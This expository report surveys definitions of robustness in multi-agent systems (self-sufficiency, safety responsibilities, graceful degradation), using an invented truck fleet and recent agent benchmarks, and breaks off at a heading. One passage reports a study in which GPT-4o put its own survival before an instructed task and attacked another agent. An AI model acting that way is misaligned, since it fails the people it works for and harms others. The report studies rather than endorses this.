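# Definitions of robustness in multi-agent systems: self-sufficiency, safety responsibilities and graceful degradation

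## What a definition of robustness has to specify

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working under adverse conditions. In a multi-agent system, where several programs or robots share a task, these conditions include one participant breaking down while the others carry on, messages getting lost, and the world changing while the participants act. Researchers have proposed definitions of robustness for such systems since the early 1990s. These definitions overlap, but a system can be robust under one and fragile under another.

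### Agents, multi-agent systems and open systems

An agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. White's doctoral thesis *CAMP-BDI* (University of Edinburgh, 2017) uses computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's well-known account, in which an intelligent agent can respond to changes around it, adopt goals on its own initiative, and interact with other agents, for instance by negotiating a contract. In a multi-agent system, several interacting agents do the system's work.

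The agents in White's thesis are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, but many of today's agents are large language models. *ResMAS* (2026) describes a team of these as a directed graph in which each node is an agent and each edge is a channel for messages. Each agent also has a prompt, the written instructions it works from.

Designers often choose a multi-agent system because they hope it will be robust. White cites Hahn and colleagues for the argument that separate components can back each other up or combine in new ways, and Kumar and Cohen for the caution that such systems need their own recovery techniques. Both points seem right, since in a team of ten agents, nine might be able to replace one that fails, but any of the ten could fail, as could the links between them. In the *ResMAS* experiments, teams with more agents and more links still generally kept more of their function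 under perturbation.

In an open multi-agent system, agents with different owners may join and leave while the system runs, as in an online market where many firms' purchasing programs trade with one another. *PLATO* (2026) separates three kinds of openness: agents come and go, tasks appear and disappear, or the agents' own goals and capabilities change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents in an open environment act on infrastructure that no single party governs and follow shared standards only if they choose to. Openness changes what counts as a failure, because an agent that disappears from a closed fleet has broken down, while one that disappears from an open market, where the designer never had a list of members, may simply have left.

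### Two fleets of trucks

An invented fleet of ten supply trucks, each of them an agent, helps show how the definitions differ. In design P, one truck carries the dispatcher, a program that assigns all ten trucks their next destinations. Each truck makes 10 deliveries a day, so the fleet makes 100, but all deliveries stop if the dispatcher's truck fails. In design Q, there is no dispatcher. The trucks divide the work among themselves, which takes some time, so each makes 9 deliveries a day and the fleet makes 90.

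Suppose that a truck which fails is out for the whole day, and that the other trucks do not make up its deliveries. The daily totals are then:

| What happens | Design P | Design Q |
|---|---|---|
| No truck fails | 100 | 90 |
| One truck fails, but not the dispatcher's | 90 | 81 |
| The dispatcher's truck fails (in Q, any one truck) | 0 | 81 |

Q is the more robust fleet for some purposes, but P delivers more in two of the three rows, and any one of nine of its ten trucks can fail without stopping the rest.

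### Faults, failures and perturbations

Engineers who work on dependable computers distinguish between "fault" and "failure", which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years. Suppose the dispatcher's software has a fault, a bug that mishandles two streets with the same name. When an order for one of the streets comes in, the bug puts a wrong address in the route table, which is an error. The delivery fails when the truck goes to that address.

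*Reliability and Fault Tolerance* (Skaali, 2011), a University of Oslo lecture that reproduces slides by the computer scientists Alan Burns and Andy Wellings, points out that a system's components are themselves systems, so a component's failure is a fault in the larger system. If a truck's engine dies, the truck has failed. Its failure is a fault in the fleet, and whether the fleet also fails depends on the fleet's design. The word "failure" is therefore ambiguous in a multi-agent system unless it is clear whether it refers to one agent or to the whole system.

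As for where faults come from, Burns and Wellings (2001) repeat a list that White takes from their work of 1990. It has four entries:

- inadequate specification
- design errors in software
- processor failure
- interference on the communication subsystem

In the truck fleet these might be a specification that left out winter, the street-name bug, a burnt-out on-board computer and a jammed radio. White reports Hägg's (1997) suggestion that the last two are the ones to consider when designing fault tolerance for a running system. The division is useful but a little too neat, because a gap in the specification usually appears at run time as well. Spare copies will not help against such a gap either, because a specification error appears in every version that programmers build from that specification, according to the slides in Skaali's lecture.

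White classifies agent failures by what the agent can still do afterwards. An agent may fail totally, which White calls "death", as when a truck goes off a cliff with its radio. It may fail but remain able to inform others, as when a truck breaks an axle but can still radio for a replacement. Or a single activity may fail while the agent itself still works, as when a truck finds a gate locked and can try another.

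An agent's death is hard for the rest of the team to detect, because the only sign is that the agent has gone silent. White describes systems in which each agent sends a regular "heartbeat" signal to a monitor. The monitor needs a threshold for how long an agent can be silent before it is counted as dead. If the threshold is too short, slow agents will be counted as dead too.

A failed activity can be hard to recognise, because an agent may complete an action but get an unexpected result. In White's view, whether this counts as failure depends on the goal. If a truck unloads its crates at the right depot but the contents are smashed, it has achieved the goal "unload the crates" but not the goal "supply the depot".

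Teams of language models fail in some of the same ways. *MA-Mesh* (2026) tests such teams by abruptly terminating agents, corrupting their prompts, and corrupting the messages between them. Abrupt termination is what White calls death, and corrupted messages resemble Burns and Wellings's communication faults, although *MA-Mesh* also includes material that an agent has made up. Corrupted prompts do not fit White's classes well, because an agent with garbled instructions is still alive, can still communicate, and may carry out every activity successfully but for the wrong purpose.

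A perturbation is any change inside or outside the system that threatens its work. All the breakdowns above qualify, but a perturbation need not involve a fault. In White's delivery example, a truck plans to drive through several towns to collect cargo, and a landslip then blocks one of the roads. The truck, its software and its plan were all sound when it set out. In a second version, the road becomes slippery. The truck can still follow its plan, but with a greater risk of crashing. A crash may damage the truck and its cargo, so a change in the weather can lead to a fault that endangers later deliveries too.

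### Robustness and fault tolerance

The closest thing to an official definition is in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international standard vocabulary for systems and software engineering. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, reproduces the 2010 text, which defines robustness as "the degree to which a system or component can function correctly" when it meets "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The definition sensibly treats robustness as a matter of degree, but it omits failures of the system's own parts, so it is unclear whether the loss of a truck tests the fleet's robustness.

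The same SEBoK entry lists two rival definitions. Scott Jackson's requires a system to withstand external demands without any degradation or loss of functionality, while John Brtis's requires only an ability to resist degradation under adverse conditions. Design Q, which drops from 90 deliveries to 81 when it loses a truck, could satisfy Brtis's definition but not Jackson's, even if the loss of a truck counts as an external demand.

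The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, had collected seventeen definitions of robustness from different sciences. Lussier and colleagues read all of them as versions of one idea, the delivery of correct service despite possibly adverse situations, and sorted them by the situations they include. A definition may cover all situations, only adverse ones, only adverse ones that the specification lists, or only adverse ones that it does not list.

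On the broad readings, fault tolerance is a part of robustness. Lussier and colleagues preferred to separate the two:

- Robustness is correct service in adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment and that the designers defined only implicitly, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light.
- Fault tolerance is correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software bug.

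They concede that the line can be hard to draw in practice, especially for input and output devices. If a robot's camera returns a white image, the camera may be broken or it may be facing the sun.

The distinction between fault tolerance and robustness is even harder to maintain with several agents, because the same event can fall under both. If a truck breaks down and blocks a narrow road, the fleet has to tolerate the fault of losing a truck, while the truck behind has to be robust to an obstacle in its environment.

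Current tests of AI agents define robustness differently. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has one scale for how heavily testers reword a task and another for how often the agent's tools fail, and it calls only the first "robustness". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides robustness into three kinds, which cover tool failures, harmless changes in data formats, and reworded instructions. Both definitions are defensible, but robustness scores from the two schemes are not comparable. Work on multi-agent systems has mostly used the broad sense, which also covers the loss of an agent.

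### Three definitions, four blanks

White's thesis presents the three main definitions of robustness for multi-agent systems. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) hold that an agent needs robustness to be self-sufficient, because it must cope with situations its designer could not easily anticipate. Schillo and colleagues (2001) define robustness as the ability to meet "safety responsibilities" (preventing some undesirable condition) despite debilitation or failure. Hahn and colleagues (2003) define it as "graceful degradation of performance under perturbation". The first definition concerns the range of situations an agent must handle, the second an outcome to prevent, and the third how performance declines.

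*Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) defines robustness in a general form that makes such differences visible. A property of a system is robust if it stays invariant under a set of perturbations. Anyone using the word formally has to specify the system, the property, the perturbations and the measure of invariance. The trucks show why all four are necessary.

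A definition of robustness has to specify what counts as part of the system. For example, design P is far less fragile if the system includes a mechanic who can repair the dispatcher's truck within the hour. In an open system, where agents can join and leave, the definition also has to specify which agents belong to the system.

**Which property?** The table shows total deliveries. If the requirement is that one hospital gets its daily delivery, robustness depends on whether another truck can take over the hospital's order, not on the total.

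A definition of robustness has to specify which perturbations it covers. If only the nine trucks without the dispatcher can fail, each design keeps 90 per cent of its baseline after losing one, and P delivers nine more loads than Q. If the dispatcher's truck can also fail, P's deliveries can fall to zero.

A real system can be robust to one kind of fault and fragile to another. Alderson and Doyle recount the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in which software crashed the main flight computer. Control switched to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The backup protected against a hardware fault in one computer but not against a bug that both shared. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that perturbations consistently lowered the performance of ten language models, but that the main weaknesses varied across task environments. The target of a perturbation also mattered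 more than its type.

**How much loss is allowed?** If customers need at least 85 deliveries a day, P still meets the requirement after losing an ordinary truck, with 90, but Q misses it, with 81. If they need only 80, Q meets the requirement whichever truck fails, while P misses it in one case out of ten. The comparison also depends on whether the definition uses the average or the worst case. If every truck is equally likely to fail, P's average over the ten cases is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81, the same as Q's, but P's worst case is 0 deliveries and Q's is 81.

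In *Robustness*, a review that runs from engineering to ecology, Hüser (2006) similarly concluded that definitions from different fields contradict one another and that the word becomes usable only once one specifies the system, the property and the uncertainty of interest. The allowed loss should be specified separately, as a fourth item, because Jackson and Brtis differ on it.

White's own working definition is an example. The system is a team of agents that passes tasks down a hierarchy, and the property is that the team achieves its goals. The perturbations are unpredictable changes in the environment, combined with the chance that a failed activity does lasting damage. For the fourth element, White compares systems by the rate at which they achieve their goals, without setting a minimum rate.

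## Surviving situations the designer did not foresee

The earliest of the three main definitions comes from an article about single agents. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) asked why a chess computer seems less like an intelligent creature than a dog does, even though the computer beats nearly everyone at a hard intellectual task. They answered that the computer lacks autonomy. An entity seems autonomous if it appears to have goals of the right kinds and to choose among them, but a chess computer has only one goal, winning at chess.

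Covrigaru and Lindsay list ten characteristics that make an observer more likely to call a system autonomous, including selective attention, a variety of complex responses and no need for further programming once the system is running. The third is robustness, by which they mean that an entity can survive in circumstances too varied for anyone to have foreseen them all in detail and planned the right response to each.

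Self-sufficiency, in their account, requires robustness. A self-sufficient entity avoids danger and stays viable and intact in a varying environment without other entities intervening. A robust entity may not be self-sufficient, however. For example, a truck might cope with any road or weather and still need someone to refuel it. Self-sufficiency is a matter of degree. Human infants need frequent help to stay alive, yet people, especially parents, generally regard them as autonomous.

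This definition specifies two of the four things a definition of robustness needs, the system (a single agent) and the property (survival). It deliberately leaves the range of perturbations open-ended and gives no measure of loss, so it is unclear whether a truck that returns with a bent axle has stayed "intact".

The wording also changes in the article's closing list, where robustness is only the ability to remain viable in a varying environment, with no mention of anticipation. A truck with stored responses to fifty kinds of weather would satisfy that wording as long as it met only those fifty. It would not satisfy the fuller wording, which White repeats, because that version requires coping with situations the designer did not anticipate.

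### Goals that are never finished

Covrigaru and Lindsay treat a goal as a pair, G = {s, F}, where s is the system's current state and F is the set of final states it is trying to reach. The current state must be outside F, since otherwise the system would have nothing to do.

They explain the limits of this idea with dirty dishes. A mother who asks her child to wash the dishes in the sink sets an achievable goal, which ends when the last dish is clean. A butler who tells a new maid to always keep clean dishes in the cabinets sets a homeostatic goal, which never ends. Whenever the cabinets run low, the maid has a new achievable goal of washing some dishes.

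Staying viable is a homeostatic goal because an agent never finishes surviving. A truck that has refuelled will have to refuel again. Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that an autonomous system needs such goals in order to exist over time, and they describe them as a kind of administration for the achievable goals, which are the system's real job. For a supply truck, the deliveries are the job and the fuel is administration. (An engineer might call a homeostatic goal an invariant, a condition that has to hold throughout.)

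Survival differs from dishwashing because failure can be permanent. The maid can refill the cabinets after they empty, but a truck that has gone off a cliff cannot drive back up. Covrigaru and Lindsay note that some homeostatic goals require a system never to leave the final states, because no other states are viable. They suggest marking some states as "borderline", so that the system acts as soon as it enters one, but they call this only a patch, because it forces continuous processes into discrete states. A more serious problem for robustness is that the designer has to know which states come just before disaster. This is possible for a known danger, such as a tank running low, which the designer can handle by marking a quarter-full tank as borderline, but not for a danger that nobody has thought of.

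### Testing for the unforeseen

If robustness concerns only cases that nobody foresaw, no test can show that an agent is robust, because anyone who writes a test has foreseen the case in it. Such a definition is of little use to an engineer.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the definition concerns what the designer could plan for, so a tester may know about a case as long as the designer and the agent do not. The US defence research agency DARPA built its SAIL-ON programme around such cases. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics tasks with novel changes, describes the programme as an effort to develop AI systems that adapt when something novel happens.

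*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports a test of an agent that plays Monopoly. A separate team of testers changed the game without knowing how the agent was designed, and the agent's developers knew nothing about the changes. The testers introduced more than 20 changes of each of three types, one at a time. The agent beat a baseline agent both before and after the changes, although it missed some that can be detected only when a player takes a particular action.

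A hidden test still covers only situations that one group of testers thought of. It also works only once, because a designer who has seen the results then knows about those cases.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated the supply of surprises. Their agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. A language model studies a successful run and picks out an assumption behind it, for instance that a certain folder is writable. It then changes the environment so that the assumption is false. The instructions and the marking stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. A changed task enters the test only if the old solution now fails and a new one works. On the largest of three test sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, the success rates were:

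| Model | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 |

A model's performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well it adapted when they changed. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points lower on the changed ones.

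When Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, but not how to cope with it, the agents recovered 72 per cent of the lost performance on average. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task. Agents also did not always adapt after noticing the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 78 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47 per cent.

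Qwen3-8B, a small model, succeeded on 11 per cent of the changed tasks after training on ordinary tasks alone, and on 29 per cent when half of its training tasks were changed versions of the other half. Its score on the original tasks did not fall. None of the test tasks had appeared in training, so a designer can apparently prepare an agent for surprises without knowing what they will be. But the same software produced the changes for training and for the test, so the test changes were probably similar to those the model had practised on. The test also leaves out any change that GPT-5.5 never overcame during the test's development, so the scores cannot show how often an agent would meet a change it could not overcome.

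Newer models also have trouble with unannounced changes. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of decisions governed by a hidden rule, which they could work out by testing cases they chose. Partway through, without notice, one factor in the rule was replaced by another and a third factor reversed its effect. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. Without the change, the average score was 6 points higher, but GPT-6 Sol's score was nearly the same, so its main difficulty seems to have been finding the original rule. The changes were fairly mild, since the agents knew the four families of possible rules and the new rule always belonged to the same family as the old one.

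*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) reports a different weakness, in which agents built a working map of how their tools behaved but failed to use it once the environment shifted. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) adds changes to the agent itself, such as a model update mid-task. An agent has to survive these changes too, but a definition that mentions only a varying environment leaves them out.

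### Planning when the situation arises

Covrigaru and Lindsay's definition rules out a stored response to every situation, but it allows an agent to work out a response on the spot. The truck in White's example can compute a new route from its map when a landslip blocks its road, even if its designer never foresaw that landslip. Planning at run time is probably the most important engineering answer to unforeseen situations. It works as long as the agent's model of the world can represent what has changed. A map that marks roads only as open or closed can represent a road blocked by a landslip, but not one that is open and too weak for a loaded truck.

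Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of robot teams, turn this limit into an argument. They write f for the team's performance, x for its decisions and φ for the quantities that describe a disturbance. A designer who acts before the event takes φ as given and looks for the best decisions:

max f(x | φ), choosing x

A team that adapts during the event treats φ as open too:

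max f(x, φ), choosing x and φ

The second formula is meant to let the robots revise their description of the disturbance as they go, although read literally it would let them choose a convenient disturbance. A team can also learn afterwards by fitting φ to the record of what happened.

Prorok and colleagues argue that measures fixed in advance can deal only with disturbances that the designer's model covers. When a disturbance lies outside the model, the team has to respond during the event or afterwards.

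A designer can prepare for an effect without foreseeing its cause. A spare truck can replace one lost to a landslip, a strike or something nobody has imagined, because each leaves the fleet one truck short. Spare capacity therefore gives some protection against unforeseen events, as long as their effects are familiar.

### Robustness and resilience

*Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (Kott and Abdelzaher, 2016) splits the idea in two. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system withstands an unexpected event without losing performance, and resiliency as its ability to regain performance afterwards. The more robust of two equally good systems is the one that has more performance left after the same unexpected event. The more resilient is the one that, starting from equal damage, has recovered further after a given time.

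The two truck fleets rank differently on robustness and recovery. If the dispatcher's truck in design P fails at the start of a ten-hour day and a mechanic takes an hour to repair it, P loses an hour's work and finishes with 90 deliveries. Design Q has no mechanic, so if one of its trucks fails at the same time, it loses that truck for the whole day and finishes with 81. Q is more robust because it keeps nine tenths of its normal rate throughout, while P drops to zero for an hour. P recovers better, although the comparison is rough because the fleets did not suffer equal damage.

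Kott and Abdelzaher argue that robustness is a precondition of resiliency in systems with physical parts, because a reactor meltdown cannot be reversed the way an operator can easily roll back a database after an error. They also explain that designers keep missing things because some of the paths along which a failure can spread are invisible to them. Extra links between the parts of a system add more of these paths, even as they provide more ways around a failure.

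Prorok and colleagues instead call a team robust if it withstands disturbances within known bounds without changing its structure, and resilient if it copes with unmodelled disturbances by adapting or reorganising. Covrigaru and Lindsay's robustness is therefore close to Kott and Abdelzaher's robustness and to Prorok and colleagues' resilience. The disagreement is mostly about words, but it affects how to interpret the claim that robust systems break down under unexpected events. If "robust" is used in Prorok and colleagues' sense, the claim follows partly from the definition.

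Covrigaru and Lindsay do not distinguish between withstanding a disturbance and recovering from one. Pursuing a homeostatic goal includes restoring the desired state after a lapse, so an agent that loses performance and regains it can still be robust in their sense, provided it survives.

### A formal definition with a list of surprises

Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a precise definition for a whole team, under the name of resilience. Suppose that every agent knows some fact, such as that a bridge is open. The bridge then closes. The team has epistemic resilience if every agent comes to know the new fact within a time α₁ and goes on knowing it for at least a time β₁. In their notation, with φ₂ for the new fact:

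(¬E φ₂) U[0, α₁] (G[0, β₁) E φ₂)

Here E means "every agent knows that", U means "until, within the stated time" and G means "throughout the stated time". Agents must also act on what they know, so the definition adds action resilience. Once all the agents know the new fact, they must all be acting optimally again within a time α₂ and keep doing so for at least β₂. For the trucks, α₁ might allow half an hour for all ten to learn about the bridge, and α₂ another ten minutes for them to settle on new routes. A short α₁ has a drawback, because agents that change their beliefs on little evidence may soon have to change them again.

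The method for meeting these deadlines assumes that messages always get through, that at least one agent detects the change within a set time, and that disturbances are far enough apart for the team to recover in between. An unforeseen event could make any of these assumptions false. For example, a storm that closes the bridge may also bring down the radio mast and stop messages from getting through.

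The agents choose the new fact from a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. They do not know when the change will come or which hypothesis will be right. The definition adds precision, but the method covers only changes that someone has listed in advance.

In the main simulation, 12 agents repeatedly chose among 16 actions with noisy rewards. At step 1,400 of 2,500, the rewards changed and different actions became the best. The agents did not know when this would happen. Those that used the new method found the new best action sooner than those that simply gave old observations less and less weight.

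### Self-sufficient agents that need one another

A self-sufficient agent manages without help from others, but the point of a team is usually that its members help one another. Prorok and colleagues describe a forest search in which aerial vehicles map the area and ground vehicles retrieve the targets. To make each vehicle self-sufficient at this task, a designer would have to give it both sets of abilities, which would leave much less reason to build a team.

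Self-sufficiency comes in degrees, as it does in infants, so an agent can have enough of it to stay out of danger and still depend on others for its work. A designer can also treat the whole team as the entity. Covrigaru and Lindsay allow for this when they discuss Rodney Brooks's idea that one autonomous entity can consist of many decentralised subsystems, each dealing with the outside world. A fleet of trucks is then self-sufficient if it needs no outside help, however much the trucks rely on one another, and any mechanic it needs has to count as part of the fleet.

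The agents themselves can also cause situations the designer did not foresee. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Perfect Teammates* that most teams of language models are built on the assumption that teammates give correct, complete and prompt answers. Their benchmark includes misaligned, incomplete and missed responses, and the main agent has to find out what is wrong and recover the evidence it needs.

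Sharing data can make matters worse for a while, even when the agents are honest and reliable. In Alshammari and Bennis's simulation, with moderate noise, agents that pooled their data suffered a deeper drop after the change than agents that learned alone, because the pooled averages were out of date. The drop was also shorter, because once a few agents had found the new best action, the others quickly learned of it. Sharing also spread false alarms. Teams that used the new method with full sharing sometimes began searching together for a change before any had occurred, which cut their reward by 10 to 25 per cent for 40 to 50 steps. With noisier rewards, these false alarms disappeared, and among the agents without the new method, those that pooled their data did better than those that learned alone.

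### When the agents survive and the system fails

For a designer of multi-agent systems, the definition's most serious weakness is that it covers survival but not work. When the dispatcher's truck fails for the day, nine trucks survive in both design P and design Q, so the two fleets are equally robust by this definition, even though P makes no deliveries and Q makes 81. P may even score higher, because its trucks are parked and therefore less likely to crash.

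An agent's survival can also conflict with its job. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a grid world where agents use up energy and die when it runs out. In one experiment, they told the agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when the route led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. In another experiment, with two agents and no food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages are consistent with six trials per model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Whatever the exact figures, judging agents by survival would rank one that refuses to enter the poison above one that goes in for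 the treasure.

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón et al., 2025), groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents harvested apples from six shared trees. Apples grew back, but a tree disappeared permanently once someone took its last apple. Each group included a bot that harvested without restraint, and the researchers occasionally removed apples at random. The human groups had more apples and trees left. Communication helped the GPT-4 groups, but not enough to match the humans. Yet people and GPT-4 agents obtained apples at similar intervals, so measuring only how often each individual got apples would have shown little difference between a group preserving its trees and one using them up.

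A designer could repair the definition by giving the fleet a homeostatic goal of its own, such as keeping at least a day's supplies in the hospital's store. One truck would then need to be responsible for keeping the store from running low, and another would need to take over if the first broke down.

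## Preventing undesirable conditions despite failure

The second main definition of robustness is based on safety responsibilities, such as a duty to keep a hospital's store from running out. The term "safety responsibility" comes from software design. *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, 1999) presented a general method for designing multi-agent systems. The method is called Gaia in a longer version of the paper, *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*.

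### Liveness and safety

Wooldridge and colleagues treat a system as an organisation made up of roles. A role is like an office, such as prime minister. Different agents can hold it at different times, one agent can hold several roles, and several agents can hold the same role. Each role has permissions (the information its holder may read, change or generate), protocols (the ways its holder interacts with other roles) and responsibilities, which determine what its holder must do.

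Wooldridge and colleagues distinguish two types of responsibility, liveness and safety, using terms from Amir Pnueli's work on reactive systems, which are programs that keep responding to their surroundings. A liveness responsibility is a duty to see that "something good happens". A safety responsibility is a duty to see that "nothing bad happens", or more exactly that an acceptable state of affairs lasts through every state of the system's execution. Their examples of safety responsibilities include keeping a reactor's temperature between 0 and 100 and ensuring that an electronic commerce agent never spends more than its allocation.

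Their running example is an agent that keeps an office supplied with coffee. Its liveness responsibilities are to fill the pot whenever it is empty and to tell the workers whenever there is fresh coffee. Wooldridge and colleagues write them as a cycle:

CoffeeFiller = (Fill . InformWorkers . CheckStock . AwaitEmpty)^ω

The dots mean "followed by", and ω means that the cycle repeats for ever. The safety responsibility is a single condition:

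coffeeStock > 0

An agent breaches a safety responsibility at a definite moment, such as when the coffee stock reaches zero, and no later refill can undo the breach. Liveness has no such moment, because an agent that has left the pot empty for an hour might still fill it in the next minute. Anyone who watches a system for a limited time can therefore observe a breach of safety but never, strictly speaking, a breach of liveness.

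A liveness responsibility becomes a safety responsibility when it has a deadline. For example, if an agent must "fill the pot within ten minutes of its becoming empty" and has not done so after ten minutes, it cannot undo the breach by filling the pot later.

If "empty" refers to the stock and not just the pot, the coffee agent's responsibilities conflict, because an agent that waits for the stock to reach zero has already breached the safety condition. The agent's stock check can prevent this if its threshold is above zero, which gives the agent time to act. Such a threshold serves the same purpose as Covrigaru and Lindsay's "borderline" states.

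### From safety to robustness

Wooldridge and colleagues define a safety responsibility as a condition that must hold for as long as the role lasts, without mentioning faults. Two years later, Schillo, Bürckert and colleagues (2001) linked safety responsibilities to robustness in *Towards a Definition of Robustness for Market-Style Open Multi-Agent Systems*. This report takes their definition from White, who says they view robustness as a system's ability to meet its safety responsibilities despite debilitation or failure. Their paper probably covered more than safety, since Hahn, Fley and Schillo, in *Optimisation of Multiagent Organsiation for Robustness*, credit it with several measures of performance.

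Debilitation is damage that leaves an agent less able to do its work, such as a slipping clutch in a truck. It is distinct from failure, such as the truck falling off a cliff.

The definition can be written as an invariant. Let a run r be one possible history of the system, and r(t) its state at time t. F is a stated set of faults, such as "the loss of any three trucks", and R(F) contains every run in which the only faults are ones that F allows, including runs with no faults at all. B is the set of states in which some undesirable condition holds. The system is robust if:

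r(t) ∉ B, for every run r in R(F) and every time t

If F is empty, the requirement is a safety responsibility as Wooldridge and colleagues define it. Adding faults to F or conditions to B can only make the requirement harder to meet, so a system that is robust for a set of faults is also robust for any subset of them.

This definition specifies all four things that a definition of robustness needs. The designer names the system, the property is staying out of B, the perturbations are those in F, and no loss is allowed. It is a worst-case definition, because the system fails it if even one run enters B.

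The choice of F matters. If a second truck in design P carries a copy of the dispatcher, the fleet can survive the loss of either truck but not a bug in the dispatcher, because both copies would have it, as with the computers on Ariane 5. *Achieving Software Robustness via Large-Scale Multiagent Systems* suggests replacing identical copies with agents that have similar responsibilities but different algorithms. If two such agents disagree, one of them is wrong, and with three, a vote can correct the error.

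Covrigaru and Lindsay left the range of perturbations open, but this definition requires a list of them. The list does not have to name causes; an entry such as "any three trucks out of service" is enough.

The definition is harder to apply to an open market, even though that is the setting named in Schillo and colleagues' title. Wooldridge and colleagues intended their method for systems of fewer than 100 agents with no true conflict between them. They conceded that it did not deal with truly open systems, where agents may not share goals, and called these arguably the most important application of multi-agent systems. In a market, the parties may not agree on what belongs in B. For example, a sharp rise in fuel prices is undesirable for a trucking firm but welcome to its fuel supplier. The formula therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides whose undesirable conditions B includes.

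### Systems that do nothing

An idle system can satisfy the definition. Wooldridge and colleagues unintentionally provide a good example in their case study, a system that prepares quotes for British Telecom customers who want a network installed. The role of quote manager has two safety conditions:

- if the customer's credit rating is bad, there is no quote
- if the service is illegal, there is no quote

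The design has several agents to vet customers but only one to manage quotes. If the quote manager fails, no customer gets a quote, so both safety conditions hold forever. The system therefore satisfies the formula for robustness to the loss of this agent, even though the agent runs the whole process.

A fleet of trucks has the same problem if the only undesirable condition is a crash, because the fleet is then safest when it stays in the depot.

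This objection applies only when the undesirable conditions require an action by the system, such as issuing a quote or driving off a cliff. In that case an idle system passes, but it fails if the conditions come about unless it works to prevent them. For example, workers drink the coffee whether or not the coffee agent does anything, and patients use up a hospital's supplies whether or not the trucks run.

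A designer can therefore often fix the problem by adding a condition that takes work to maintain, such as keeping the hospital's store stocked. The alternative is to require liveness as well as safety. Wooldridge and colleagues do this for roles, where an agent has to produce something while keeping to its safety conditions. The definition White reports requires only safety.

### The hospital's stock

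Suppose a hospital uses 60 units of supplies a day and each delivery brings one unit. Its store holds 100 units and starts full. Ten trucks serve the hospital first and other customers with whatever capacity is left. The only undesirable condition is the hospital running out of supplies. Four of the trucks then fail and stay out of service.

In design Q, which has no dispatcher, the six remaining trucks make 6 × 9 = 54 deliveries a day. This is 6 fewer than the hospital needs, so after n days its stock is:

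100 − 6n

The hospital has 4 units left at the end of day 16 and runs out on day 17.

In design P, if the dispatcher survives, the six remaining trucks make 6 × 10 = 60 deliveries a day. The hospital uses 60 units a day, so its stock never falls. If the dispatcher's truck is one of the four that failed, there are no deliveries, so the hospital has 40 units left after the first day and runs out on day 2.

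The same calculation for other numbers of lost trucks gives the day on which the stock runs out:

| Trucks lost | Design Q | Design P, dispatcher survives | Design P, dispatcher lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | never | never | day 2 |
| 4 | day 17 | never | day 2 |
| 5 | day 7 | day 10 | day 2 |

Which fleet is robust depends on F. If F allows the loss of any three trucks, Q is robust and P is not, since losing the dispatcher's truck alone stops P's deliveries. If F allows the loss of any four trucks except the dispatcher's, P is robust and Q is not. If F allows the loss of any four trucks, neither fleet is robust.

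Debilitation can also favour P. If bad fuel slows every truck by 40 per cent, P still makes 60 deliveries a day because its dispatcher is unharmed. Q makes only 54, so the hospital eventually runs out.

The hospital's store also gives the fleet time to recover. Suppose a mechanic takes a day to repair the dispatcher's truck. P makes no deliveries that day, but the hospital still has 40 units when they resume, so P is robust to this fault. Kott and Abdelzaher's distinction between robustness and resiliency does not matter under the safety definition, as long as the system recovers before the undesirable condition occurs. Q has much longer to recover. If one of its four lost trucks is back by the end of day 16, the fleet makes 63 deliveries a day and the hospital's stock starts to grow again.

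The formula does not count deliveries to the other customers, because failing to serve them is not on the list of undesirable conditions. After serving the hospital, Q can make 30 deliveries a day to them with every truck working, but only 3 with three trucks lost. P can make 40 at full strength and none after losing four ordinary trucks. Both fleets are still fully robust by the formula in these cases.

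### Pass or fail

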